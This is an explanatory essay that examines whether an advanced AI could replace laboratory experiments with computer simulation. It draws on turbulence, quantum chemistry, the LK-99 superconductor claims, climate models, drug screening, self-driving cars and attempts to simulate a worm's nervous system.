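The grid therefore needs about Re^(3/4) points in each direction, or Re^(9/4) in all. The number of time steps also grows as Re^(3/4), because the steps shrink along with the spacing. Total computing grows as the product of the two, Re³, so a tenfold increase in the Reynolds number requires a thousand times as much computing. The growth is steeper close to a solid surface. Lecture slides from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, compare a model aeroplane with a full-sized one whose Reynolds number is 50 times higher. Under the cube law, simulating the full-sized aircraft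 would take 125,000 times as much computing, but the slides give a factor of a million.

The best-known forecast of when such a simulation will be possible comes from Philippe Spalart, a turbulence specialist at Boeing. Spalart (2000), in *Strategies for turbulence modelling and simulations*, estimated the grid that each method would need for a complete aircraft, and used the growth of computing power to work out roughly when it would become feasible. Slides by Spalart (2012) give these figures for a Boeing wing:

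| Method | Reliance on formulas fitted to experiments | Grid points | In service at Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS: computes every eddy | none | 10²⁰ | 2080 |
| Large-eddy simulation (LES): computes the larger eddies | low | 10¹¹ | 2045 |
| Detached-eddy simulation (DES): computes large eddies away from the surface | medium | 10⁷ to 10⁸ | 2010, for parts of the aircraft |
| Reynolds-averaged (RANS): computes only the average flow | high | 10⁷ | 1995 |

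Others have estimated fewer points. Lecture slides by Deck, an aerodynamicist, give more than 10¹⁶ for an airliner. The KTH slides give 10¹⁷ and a date of 2055, but that date is based on computing power doubling every 18 months. If it doubles every two years, the same calculation gives 2070.

Spalart's date has held up so far. By 2025, the largest direct simulation of turbulence had about 3.5 × 10¹³ points. P. K. Yeung and colleagues at Georgia Tech ran it on Frontier, simulating turbulence in an idealised box without an aircraft. Reaching 10²⁰ points requires about three million times as many points and, because the time steps also get shorter, about 400 million times as much computing. If computing power doubles every two years, that will take another 57 years, until the early 2080s.

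Aircraft makers don't need to wait, because they often want to know only the average flow. Spalart quotes a colleague's remark that "we should not compute 1-centimetre eddies over a Boeing 747". RANS is the most widely used method in industry, according to *Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases* (2022), although it suffers most from model error. In *Turbulence Prediction in Aerospace CFD*, Spalart and Strelets (2019) judged that cruising flight could be predicted fairly well, but that stall, landing gear and the slow flight of take-off and landing remained hard to predict.

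Adding detail to a simulation doesn't always make it more accurate. In one of the tests on Spalart's 2012 slides, the measured drag coefficient of a blunt object was between 1.15 and 1.25. A steady two-dimensional RANS simulation gave 0.78. Letting the flow vary in time raised the result to 1.73, which is further from the measured range. Adding the third dimension as well brought it to 1.24, within the range. The DES method, which needs more computing, gave 1.26.

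### Electrons

Electrons are much harder to simulate exactly. Quantum mechanics describes N electrons by a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all N. A program can't handle the electrons one at a time, because they repel each other, so where one is likely to be depends on where the others are. On a grid with K points along each side, one electron has K³ possible positions, so N electrons have K^(3N) possible arrangements. Even if K is only 10, each extra electron multiplies the storage by a thousand. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons. Their wavefunction would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, about 10,000 times the number of atoms in the observable universe.

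Chemists can store a wavefunction more compactly, but the storage needed still grows exponentially. They pick a limited set of orbitals, which are patterns that an electron can occupy, and list every way of distributing the electrons among them. Propane, in the simplest standard description, has 26 electrons in 23 orbitals, which gives 1.3 trillion combinations. That was about the limit of exact calculations in 2024. Doubling both the electrons and the orbitals multiplies the number of combinations by 24 trillion.

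All the methods fast enough to be practical are approximations. Density functional theory (DFT) replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point in space, which depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density determines the lowest energy of the system, but nobody has a usable exact formula for calculating that energy from the density, so part of the interaction between electrons has to be approximated. The simplest version, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a gas of uniform density. A method called GW, which takes more computing, calculates how the surrounding electrons weaken the repulsion between any two. Coupled cluster starts from a rough wavefunction and adds corrections for electrons that move in pairs and larger groups.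 Its CCSD(T) version is the usual standard of accuracy for ordinary molecules.

| Method | Cost grows as | Cost of doubling the system | Growth in system size from 1,000 times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT (LDA) | N³ | 8 times | 10 times |
| GW | N⁴ | 16 times | 5.6 times |
| CCSD(T) | N⁷ | 128 times | 2.7 times |
| Exact, starting from propane | exponential | 24 trillion times | about 1.2 times |

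These exponents are for the standard algorithms, and a better algorithm can have a lower one. Electrons that are far apart hardly affect each other's motion, so a program can skip most of the corrections that link them. In 2013, Christoph Riplinger, Frank Neese and colleagues used this shortcut to run a CCSD(T) calculation on crambin, a protein with 644 atoms, far too many for the ordinary N⁷ version. The shortcut adds a small error, and it works less well in metals, where electrons spread through the whole material.

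### The band-gap argument

A computational physicist who doubts the strong claim has used the band gap, a well-studied property of materials, to show how much computing extra detail takes in practice. A material's band gap is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb, and transistors depend on it. If an AI were given the composition and crystal structure of a material it had never seen, how long would it take to calculate the band gap to within one per cent?

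The physicist imagines a 128-core computer that takes one minute to run LDA on 100 outer electrons, roughly the number in a simple oxide's ten-atom repeating unit. To keep the comparison simple, the physicist assumes that the two methods' running times differ only in their exponents.

| Outer electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

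Even with unlimited computing time, a user would not get the band gap to within one per cent. LDA often gives less than half the true gap, and a fast version of GW is sometimes wrong by 20 per cent or more. The fuller version that Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev published in 2006 is accurate for some materials, but it misses by 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 11 per cent for zinc oxide and 8 per cent for diamond, one of the simplest crystals. An 8 per cent error is enough to predict a blue-green LED instead of a green one. The physicist concludes that no current method can guarantee one per cent accuracy for every material, and that no law of nature requires a practical method to exist.

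Some of the estimates are too high. The titanium dioxide example uses 1,000 electrons per repeating unit, but rutile, the most common form, has only 76, from two titanium atoms and four oxygen atoms. Solving the exact equation would still be hopeless, because the wavefunction would need 10²²⁸ numbers. The overestimated running times matter more. LineShine has over 100,000 times as many cores as the imagined computer, so if the work divided perfectly, the 19,000 years would shrink to about two months. Real programs have done better. In 2020, Mauro Del Ben and colleagues ran GW calculations on more than 10,000 electrons within minutes, using all 27,648 graphics processors of the Summit supercomputer.

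GW has also become more accurate. In 2023, van Schilfgaarde and colleagues added a further interaction between electrons to the method and tested it on about 40 well-understood semiconductors. The addition removed much of GW's systematic error but required more computing.

The physicist left room for an AI to make some progress. Better approximations might turn up, and more computing would make it practical to use those that need too much computing now. Machine learning might help too, although a model trained on DFT results inherits DFT's errors. One objection was that the same reasoning would have ruled out AlphaFold, since the exact equations for a protein are just as unmanageable. The physicist accepted that something similar might work for band gaps but saw little sign of it yet. AlphaFold also had well over 100,000 measured protein structures to learn from.

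Physicists find these calculations useful despite the errors, because they can replace some experiments. Physicists can screen thousands of candidate materials with a method that needs little computing, discard 90 per cent, apply a more accurate method to the rest, and make only the last few in a laboratory. They also simulate things that are hard to measure, such as how defects move through a crystal, after checking the model against properties that are easier to measure.

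The remaining argument depends on requiring one per cent accuracy for any material. A designer who can choose the material doesn't need that, and can use silicon, whose band gap physicists have already measured. But if the design needs a new material, the designer has to work out from the calculation alone whether the error will be as large as it was for zinc oxide.

### What complexity theory can and cannot rule out

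Other critics argue from the theory of computation. In *Contra EY*, a 2022 blog post replying to Yudkowsky, Nikita Sokolsky identifies two assumptions behind the idea that an AI could perfect its inventions in simulation: that physical systems are computable, and that a computer can simulate them efficiently. According to Sokolsky, the second requires either that P = NP or that the problems an AI needs to solve are not NP-hard. He thinks neither assumption is reasonable.

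P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, even if finding them takes much longer. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem that quickly.

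The first assumption is a minor obstacle. Space and time may be continuous, and a computer can store only a limited number of digits, but engineers don't need infinitely many. A fine enough grid gave the temperature of the copper rod to whatever accuracy they needed.

The second condition is stronger than the claim about simulation needs, because NP-hardness describes the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points in a problem from chip manufacturing. Protein folding is NP-hard in simplified models, but many real proteins fold within milliseconds. No known physical process gets around NP-hardness either, so a protein chain that was a truly hard case would probably get stuck before it finished folding. Evolution has kept chains that fold reliably.

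The essayist Gwern Branwen collected replies of this kind in *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014). An approximate solution is often good enough, and a program that runs a hundred times faster is valuable even if its running time still grows with the same exponent. An AI competing with people only has to do better than they do, so it doesn't need the best possible answer.

These replies refute the claim that complexity theory makes simulation impossible, but they don't show that the simulations an AI needs are practical, because complexity theory counts even N⁷ scaling as efficient. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that an efficient version of the exact DFT formula, valid for every system, would make it possible to efficiently solve every problem in a class called QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. Almost nobody expects that to be possible, even on a quantum computer. So however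 intelligent an AI is, it probably can't find one efficient formula that is exact for every system, but it could still find better approximations for the materials it uses.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Brian Tomasik argues that, unless there are shortcuts, simulating a physical process very precisely seems to take more matter and energy than the process itself. Computers that simulate a folding protein contain vastly more atoms than the protein and run far more slowly. (Even Anton 3 runs about 400 million times slower than a real protein.) By the same reasoning, even a superintelligence with billions of planets could simulate only billions of planets in full detail. Tomasik thinks it would have to use coarser models and might still run laboratory experiments on questions such as how life begins.

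This is a serious problem for the prediction in *Think Twice* that computers will simulate everyday objects atom by atom. A gram of water contains about 10²³ atoms. Storing a position and a velocity for each, at 48 bytes per atom, would alone fill about 240 billion 20-terabyte hard drives. But hardly anyone needs to know where every atom is. Simulating a few thousand molecules is enough to estimate the water's density or how fast heat moves through it, because the rest behave the same way on average. Tomasik's limit applies mainly to objects whose details differ from place to place and all matter.

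Wolfram similarly qualifies his own argument that some systems can be predicted only by computing every step. Even those systems, he writes, always have "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects of their behaviour that can be predicted with little effort. Science and engineering have mostly worked within these pockets, and he expects AI to help find more.

He also tested how well a neural network could find them. He trained one with about 800,000 parameters to predict the second half of a cellular automaton's pattern from the first half, using 32 million examples. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change according to a simple fixed rule. The network was usually right where the pattern was simple, but got only the rough outline where the pattern was complicated. More training seemed unlikely to help much. A network this small is weak evidence about what a superintelligence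 could do, but the test shows why being roughly right may not be enough, since once a prediction was slightly off, everything after it got worse.

An AI building a machine can avoid many of these limits by choosing parts that are easier to simulate, but an AI trying to cure a disease has to work with the human body as it is, including any parts that can't be simulated accurately with a simpler model.

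### What quantum computers could change

A quantum computer could store a wavefunction directly. Its basic units, qubits, can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and describing the joint state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers on an ordinary computer. The propane calculation would need only 46 qubits for the wavefunction, two for each orbital, plus others to carry out the calculation. But measuring the qubits doesn't reveal all those numbers, so the program has to extract one useful result, such as the molecule's energy.

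Real qubits make frequent errors, so a reliable machine would need many physical qubits for each one the program uses. A common test case is the cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated in 2021 that calculating its lowest energy would take about four million physical qubits and just under four days. In 2025, Athena Caesura and colleagues reported algorithms that cut estimated running times for such molecules about a hundredfold compared with earlier methods on similar machines, though both studies' estimates are for hardware that nobody has built yet.

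Researchers disagree about whether the advantage over ordinary computers would be exponential. In *Evaluating the evidence for exponential quantum advantage in ground-state quantum chemistry* (2023), Seunghoon Lee and colleagues pointed out that the standard quantum method must start from a guess at the wavefunction. The method's chance of success depends on how close the guess is to the true wavefunction, and simple guesses can get exponentially worse as the molecule grows. If chemists can find a good guess with little computing, an ordinary computer may be able to finish the calculation too. For the molecules they examined, the computing that the best classical approximations needed to reach a given accuracy seemed to grow as a power of the system's size. They found no evidence so far of an exponential advantage across chemistry, although a smaller advantage could still be useful.

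Their study was about the lowest-energy state of a molecule. The case for quantum computers is stronger for simulating how electrons move, for example after a molecule absorbs light, because the computing needed by known classical methods can grow exponentially with the simulated time.

The 2023 result is better for the strong claim than it may seem. If ordinary computers can accurately calculate the energies of most real molecules in computing time that grows only as a power of the molecule's size, an AI could do much of its chemistry without waiting for a quantum computer. The exponent would still have to be low enough to make the calculations practical for the molecules it would build.

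## Why can a simulation be wrong when the laws of physics are known?

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known and the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. Most simulations solve simpler equations instead, which introduces model error.

### More computing, same mistake

If we put the earlier copper rod with the leaky insulation in a cold store at 0 degrees, its middle will be at 6.1 degrees after thirty seconds. The program calculates a different temperature because it ignores the leak.

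| Arithmetic | Prediction | Numerical error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.46 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 8 times | 6.56 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| 64 times | 6.58 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| unlimited | 6.59 | 0 | 0.49 |

The prediction gets worse as the grid gets finer, because the coarse grid's numerical error happened to cancel part of the model error. In a room at 30 degrees, the same leak would leave the middle at about 7.0 degrees. The total error would then fall from about 0.5 degrees to 0.4 and stay there. In general, the total error is at most

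A/C^q + M

where C is the computing spent, M is the model error, and A and q depend on the method (for the rod, q is 2/3). Once the first term is much smaller than M, further computing gives only more digits of the wrong answer. To reduce M, the programmer has to change the equations.

In density functional theory, the approximate equation is the functional, which gives the electrons' energy from their density. The closest equivalent to a grid is the basis set, the simple functions from which the program builds the orbitals. Liang and Head-Gordon (2025), in *Gold-Standard Chemical Database 137 (GSCDB137)*, tested 29 functionals on 8,377 reference values, mostly energy differences, and used large basis sets to keep the numerical error small. For one system containing excited helium, an even larger basis set cut a leading functional's error from 10.7 to 3.0 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol).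 Most of the remaining error presumably comes from the functional.

### What a small energy error does to a reaction

An error of 3 kcal/mol sounds minor, since breaking a typical carbon–carbon bond takes more than 80. But the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on its energy barrier E, the energy that molecules need before they can react:

rate = A exp(−E/RT)

Here T is the temperature, R is the gas constant, and A is roughly how often the molecules have a chance to react. At room temperature RT is only 0.59 kcal/mol, so an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted rate about 5-fold, an error of 1.4 about 10-fold, and an error of 3 about 160-fold. If a chemist calculates a barrier of 20 kcal/mol for a molecule that rearranges, half the molecules should rearrange in a little under a minute. That will actually take more than two hours if the true barrier is 23 kcal/mol,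 or a third of a second if it is 17.

The rate factors below follow from each functional's average error on the 876 barriers in the benchmark's largest barrier set.

| Functional | Average error in barrier (kcal/mol) | Effect on room-temperature rate |
|---|---|---|
| ωB97M-V | 1.4 | 10-fold |
| PBE0 | 4.4 | nearly 2,000-fold |
| B3LYP | 5.6 | about 12,000-fold |
| revPBE | 10.3 | about 35 million-fold |

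The first three are hybrids, which take more computing because they include part of an exact expression for one of the interactions between electrons. B3LYP was for many years the most popular functional in chemistry, but Liang and Head-Gordon now recommend it only for molecular shapes and vibrations. For reaction energies, even the best hybrids miss by 1 to 5 kcal/mol on most test sets, and by about 5 for clusters of metal atoms. Their errors are smaller for the weak attractions between molecules, usually below 1 kcal/mol.

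Chemists can still design reactions by calculation despite these errors. When they compare two similar reactions, much of the error is common to both and cancels. They can also allow a margin for error. For 99 per cent of the molecules to take the intended route instead of a rival one, the intended route's barrier has to be about 2.7 kcal/mol lower. If each calculated barrier is off by 1.4 kcal/mol, a design with a calculated difference of 7 is fairly safe, but one with a difference of 3 needs a test. However, they may not find a reaction that has the larger margin and also meets the need.

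The benchmark also offers some support for the strong claim. Its reference values come mostly from coupled-cluster calculations, and in places Liang and Head-Gordon replaced older sets of measured values with calculated ones. So for small, well-behaved molecules, calculation has already taken over from measurement as the standard. But Liang and Head-Gordon left out reactions whose reference values they considered unreliable, so the benchmark probably overstates DFT's accuracy on the hardest molecules.

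A functional that predicts one property well can also predict another badly. ωB97M-V was the best hybrid overall, but its errors in predicting how molecules respond to electric fields were about 1.8 times the benchmark's baseline for a good hybrid. Several older functionals came close to that baseline. Liang and Head-Gordon suspect that the designers of ωB97M-V fitted it too closely to energies.

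### LK-99

In late July 2023, a start-up in Seoul announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at normal pressure and at temperatures up to at least 127 degrees Celsius. A superconductor carries current without resistance, and every confirmed one needs either severe cold or extreme pressure. Physicists cannot reliably calculate whether a new material of this kind will superconduct, so several groups used DFT to check LK-99 for features that known high-temperature superconductors share.

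One of these features is a flat band, a group of electron states with nearly the same energy. Electrons in a flat band move slowly and influence each other strongly, which sometimes leads to superconductivity. Within days of the announcement, Griffin (2023) released a preprint, *Origin of correlated isolated flat bands in copper-substituted lead phosphate apatite*, which reported two very flat, half-filled bands at the energy that matters for conduction. Some readers took this as theoretical support for the Korean claim.

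Griffin's preprint described "tantalizing theoretical signatures" in LK-99, but it did not predict that the material would superconduct or give a temperature at which it might. A copper atom can replace lead at two kinds of site in the crystal, and the flat bands appeared at the right energy for only one of them. In the same calculation, copper had a lower energy at the other site by 1.08 electronvolts, or about 25 kcal/mol, so Griffin concluded that the version with the flat bands might be difficult to make.

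Other researchers got similar results and were similarly cautious about them. *First-principles study on the electronic structure of Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (x=0, 1)* (2023) also found a half-filled flat band and suggested that such bands "may be connected" with the reported superconductivity. In *Pb-apatite framework as a generator of novel flat-band CuO based physics* (2023), Kurleto, Lany and colleagues compared a crystal held to a symmetrical shape with one free to distort. They thought the flat bands could support superconductivity, but that their flatness could also make the crystal distort in a way that removes the conducting electrons.

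In *Comment on "Origin of correlated isolated flat bands in copper-substituted lead phosphate apatite"*, Swift and Lyons (2023) then found that the half-filled band was probably a product of the functional. They first repeated the calculation with a functional similar to Griffin's and got the same flat band, which makes a numerical mistake unlikely. When they switched to a hybrid functional, the half-filled band split into a full band and an empty one about 0.9 electronvolts higher, which would make the pure compound an insulator.

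The simpler functional is known to give the electrons on oxygen atoms too high an energy. In LK-99, some of the copper electrons share states with the oxygen, so the error raised their energy too, until they mixed with the empty copper states above. Griffin had checked the result by varying U, a correction applied to the copper electrons, and the flat band stayed in place. The check missed the error because it came from how the approximate equations treat the oxygen electrons, which U does not correct.

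*How science sleuths showed LK-99 isn't a superconductor* (Garisto, 2023), a news report in *Nature*, describes the experiments. A team at Peking University found that its samples partly rose over a magnet because they were weakly ferromagnetic, like iron filings. The sharp drop in resistance came from copper sulphide, an impurity that the recipe produces in large amounts. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised that the reported temperature of the drop, 104.8 degrees, was close to the temperature at which copper sulphide changes structure. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences made one sample with 5 per cent copper sulphide and another with 70 per cent, and only the second showed the drop in resistance. On 14 August, a Max Planck group in Stuttgart reported pure crystals of LK-99, which were transparent, purple and insulating, with a resistance of millions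 of ohms.

The hybrid calculation was therefore right about the pure compound. But no calculation on a perfect crystal could have explained the Korean measurements, because most of what the team saw came from a different substance mixed into the sample. The crystal structure was also uncertain. A US–European group measured it with X-rays before doing its own calculations, and found that the electrons in the flat bands were stuck in place. A year later, in *Postmortem analysis and possible rebirth of LK-99*, Panas (2024) accepted that experiments had refuted the superconductivity but proposed another position for the copper atoms.

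### Clouds and future warming

Many climate models use grid cells about 100 kilometres wide, so a single cell can contain both clouds and clear sky. The model needs a subgrid model, an approximate formula that stands in for processes smaller than the grid. A simple one, which Hilding Sundqvist and colleagues published in 1989, estimates the cloudy share of a cell from its average relative humidity H:

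cloudy share = 1 − √((1 − H)/(1 − H₀))

H₀ is the average humidity at which the first clouds form somewhere in the cell. If H is 90 per cent, clouds cover 29 per cent of the cell when H₀ is 80 per cent and 37 per cent when H₀ is 75 per cent. The equations of fluid motion don't supply H₀, so modellers adjust it until the simulated clouds resemble the real ones. A value that works in today's climate may not work in a warmer one. Most current models use more elaborate formulas, but these also contain numbers that modellers have to adjust.

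Estimates of the eventual warming from doubling carbon dioxide generally run from about 2 to 5 degrees, according to *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* (2026), and several models in CMIP6, a large international comparison, give more than 5. The response of clouds is the most uncertain part. *Weather and Climate Without Fluid Mechanics* (2026) notes that forty years of ever-larger simulations have not narrowed the disagreement about either clouds or total warming.

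A small difference in the planet's energy balance greatly changes the predicted warming. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 watts per square metre. If the planet sends 1.3 more watts per square metre into space for each degree it warms, it has to warm by 3 degrees to restore the balance. *Recent Weakening of the Global Radiative Feedback* (2026) found that estimates of this response over the historical period differed between atmospheric models with a standard deviation of 0.43 watts per square metre per degree. About 80 per cent of the variance came from the atmosphere's random variability and differences between the models, and the rest from differences in surface temperature. Clouds account for only part of that spread, but if a difference of 0.43 carried over to long-term warming, the predicted warming would be 2.3 or 4.5 degrees instead of 3. For each degree of warming, that difference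 is less than a fifth of one per cent of the roughly 240 watts of sunlight the planet absorbs per square metre.

Researchers disagree about how to reduce the uncertainty. Many expect finer grids to help, although grids fine enough for low clouds are still decades away and would still need formulas for how droplets form and freeze. *Weather and Climate Without Fluid Mechanics* suggests that the formulas may be the problem. Some treat a cloud as a continuous rising plume, for example, while others treat it as a series of separate bubbles. A physically correct formula should in principle work as well on a 100-kilometre grid as on a 1-kilometre grid. If the formulas are the problem, an AI might improve climate forecasts by finding a better theory of clouds, without waiting for a bigger computer. It would still need observations, or very detailed simulations of small areas, to test the theory.

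### A better test or more tests

An AI could use a fast but inaccurate simulation to screen an enormous number of designs and build only the most promising. Drug companies have tried something similar with laboratory tests. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) notes that chemists became perhaps 800 times more productive at making drug-like molecules during the 1980s and 1990s, and that testing these molecules against proteins later became ten times cheaper. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

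Their explanation depends on what they call predictive validity, the correlation between a candidate's score in a test and its eventual result in patients. A correlation of 1 means that the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means that it is no better than chance. In their model, each candidate has a test score and a true quality, both following bell curves, and the company keeps only the candidates with the highest scores. Suppose one candidate in a hundred would make a good drug. The model then gives these chances that a selected candidate is good:

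| Correlation with result in patients | Keep top 1 in 1,000 | Keep top 1 in 10,000 | Keep top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |

A company that keeps one candidate in a thousand, using a test with a correlation of 0.4, gets a good one 14 per cent of the time. Testing ten times as many candidates raises the chance to 21 per cent, while improving the correlation to 0.5 instead raises it to 23 per cent. With a poor test, improving the correlation from 0.2 to 0.3 helps more than testing a hundred times as many candidates. Extra screening is most useful when the test is already good, so more computing would help an accurate simulation a great deal and a poor one very little.

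Running several mediocre tests in a row doesn't make up for the lack of a good one. In another of Scannell and Bosley's examples, one candidate in ten is good, and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a 0.9 correlation with the final result needs 14 candidates for each good one it finds. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 need 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 need 70, and the candidates they select are still less likely to be good than those selected by the single test. Adding a second test can even make the selection worse if it agrees closely with the first but poorly with the final result. Much the same applies to simulations. Several DFT studies agreed about LK-99's flat bands, but their agreement was weak evidence to the extent that their functionals shared the same fault.

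Scannell and Bosley suggest that drug research became less efficient largely because companies have already learned to treat the diseases with good laboratory models, leaving those with poor models. That is a hypothesis, and the bell curves are a simplification, though other distributions often gave similar results. Their calculation also doesn't show that an AI would be stuck with a poor test, because the AI could use its computing power to run a more accurate simulation on fewer candidates. Judging by the table, this is often the better choice. But the AI would have to know which simulation was more accurate, and according to Scannell and Bosley, most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 in correlation too small to notice or impossible to measure.

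### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, if that means establishing that it is true. Natural systems are open, so influences that the model leaves out can always affect them. A groundwater model, for instance, can't include every crack in the rock or every well that somebody might drill later.

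Oreskes and colleagues also argued that it is a logical fallacy to conclude that a model is correct because its prediction was, since different models can make the same prediction. Errors can also cancel, as they did in the cold store, where the coarse grid's prediction was closer to the thermometer reading than the fine grid's. Jeffrey Kiehl described a real example in 2007. He found that climate models whose sensitivity to carbon dioxide differed by a factor of two or more could all reproduce the warming of the twentieth century, because the more sensitive models assumed a weaker overall push towards warming. Oreskes and colleagues thought that a successful prediction gives a model partial support, and that models are most useful as aids to thinking.

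Engineers accept most of this but still use simulations. TU Delft's engineering textbook *Verification, Calibration and Validation* explains why, starting from the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. An engineer models only the part of a system that matters, and only as accurately as the question requires. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics applied the same idea in 1998 when it defined validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses. In *Validating Idealized Models*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg argues that people who build deliberately simplified models aren't trying to describe their subject truthfully, so a theory about confirming truths is a poor guide to judging those models.

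The two sides partly mean different things by "validation", and Rykiel (1996) found the same confusion in ecology, where some researchers called validation essential and others called it impossible. The engineers' meaning is more useful for deciding whether to skip an experiment, because a simulation of a bridge doesn't need to be true in every detail. But validation in this sense justifies relying on the model only for the stated use. The aircraft simulations that predict cruising flight fairly well are still unreliable near stall, and checking ωB97M-V on reaction energies gave little information about its accuracy in electric fields.

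How often somebody can check a simulation also matters. Weather and climate models use much the same equations for the same open system, and both rely on approximate formulas for clouds. Weather forecasters can compare each day's forecast with the actual weather, so they know roughly how large their errors are. Climate modellers can test their models against the past, but they can't measure the error in a forecast for doubled carbon dioxide until the world has warmed.

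## What has to be measured before a simulation can predict a real system?

Even with perfect equations, a simulation needs inputs, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that these are the main obstacle to the strong claim. His article for Understanding AI, *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, responds to a reader, Isaac King, who thought an AI could practise real-world tasks the way DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, by playing against itself. King reasoned that the world, like chess, follows fairly simple rules, those of physics, but with many more possible moves. Lee replied that a program that wins at chess has won the real game, but designing a rocket in simulation is a different and probably easier problem than designing a real one. To make the simulation realistic enough, somebody must first collect data by the same slow methods people use now.

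### Cars and rockets

Lee's main example is Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. By 2021 its software had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads. Engineers could check the simulator against the real miles. When Lee was writing, Waymo's cars crashed much less often than the average human driver, but they struggled with unusual traffic and with directions from police officers. They also didn't yet carry passengers on freeways without a human driver. Lee pointed out that many of these situations are hard to simulate. For example, what a police officer does next depends on the officer's brain.

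Waymo has improved since then. In November 2025 it opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported the same year that in 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had about 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places. So Waymo could drive more safely than most people without simulating brains. But it had also driven more than 100 million real miles by then, which fits Lee's view that good simulators depend on data.

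Some problems still appeared only on the street. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked the road. A simulation of one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this backlog. But Waymo already knew how many cars and staff it had, so a more careful planner could have predicted the problem without new data.

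Rocket failures divide in a similar way. Lee mentions parts that aren't rated for the conditions, fuel that sloshes in the tank and forgotten steps on a checklist. A simulator could include all of these, but engineers who know about a mistake can usually avoid it in the real rocket too. The difficult failures are the ones nobody has thought of.

SpaceX lost a Falcon 1 rocket in 2007 when propellant sloshed in its upper stage. The company had simulated sloshing and concluded that the control system would damp it, but had not allowed for a knock to the upper stage during separation or the sharp steering correction that followed. Engineers already knew the physics and the rocket's dimensions, so an AI with plenty of computing power could have simulated thousands of bad separations, probably including this one.

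Essential data can come from testing parts rather than the whole machine. A Falcon 9 broke up in 2015 because, by SpaceX's account, a strut inside a tank snapped at about a fifth of its rated load. Reasoning about the design could not have shown that this strut was weak, and a fivefold safety margin was not enough to prevent the failure. SpaceX investigated without more launches by testing a large number of struts on the ground, and found others that failed early.

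A designer can also manage without some measurements by making the design tolerant of error. Lee accepts that simulation works for simple mechanical tasks, such as solving a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, as OpenAI did. Instead of precisely measuring the real hand's friction and other properties, OpenAI varied them at random in simulation until the control software could handle the whole range. The real hand succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent on the hardest scrambles. This method works only if the true values fall within the range the designers chose.

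None of this helps much with Lee's military example, an AI that plans a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The planner would need to know where Taiwan's troops are, what weapons it has hidden and whether its soldiers would keep fighting. A better reasoner could infer more from satellite photographs and intercepted messages, but many answers would still fit the evidence, and China can't stage trial invasions to find out which is right.

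### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, is a small test of how much a simulation needs. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of the connections between these neurons, traced from electron microscope images. A laptop could easily run a simple simulation of 302 neurons, but according to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), nobody had made one that behaves like the worm. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, thinks this is partly because of a lack of funding and partly because simulating brains is harder than people expected.

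A wiring map of a nervous system shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another, and often not whether the effect is to excite or inhibit. A simulation also needs each neuron's electrical properties, which researchers have measured in only some neurons. Neurons also release neuropeptides, chemicals that drift to cells the releasing neuron doesn't touch, so the map doesn't show these signals.

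Researchers have begun to measure some of what is missing. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues used light to switch on individual neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of those in the head. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring alone, partly because some signals travel outside the wiring.

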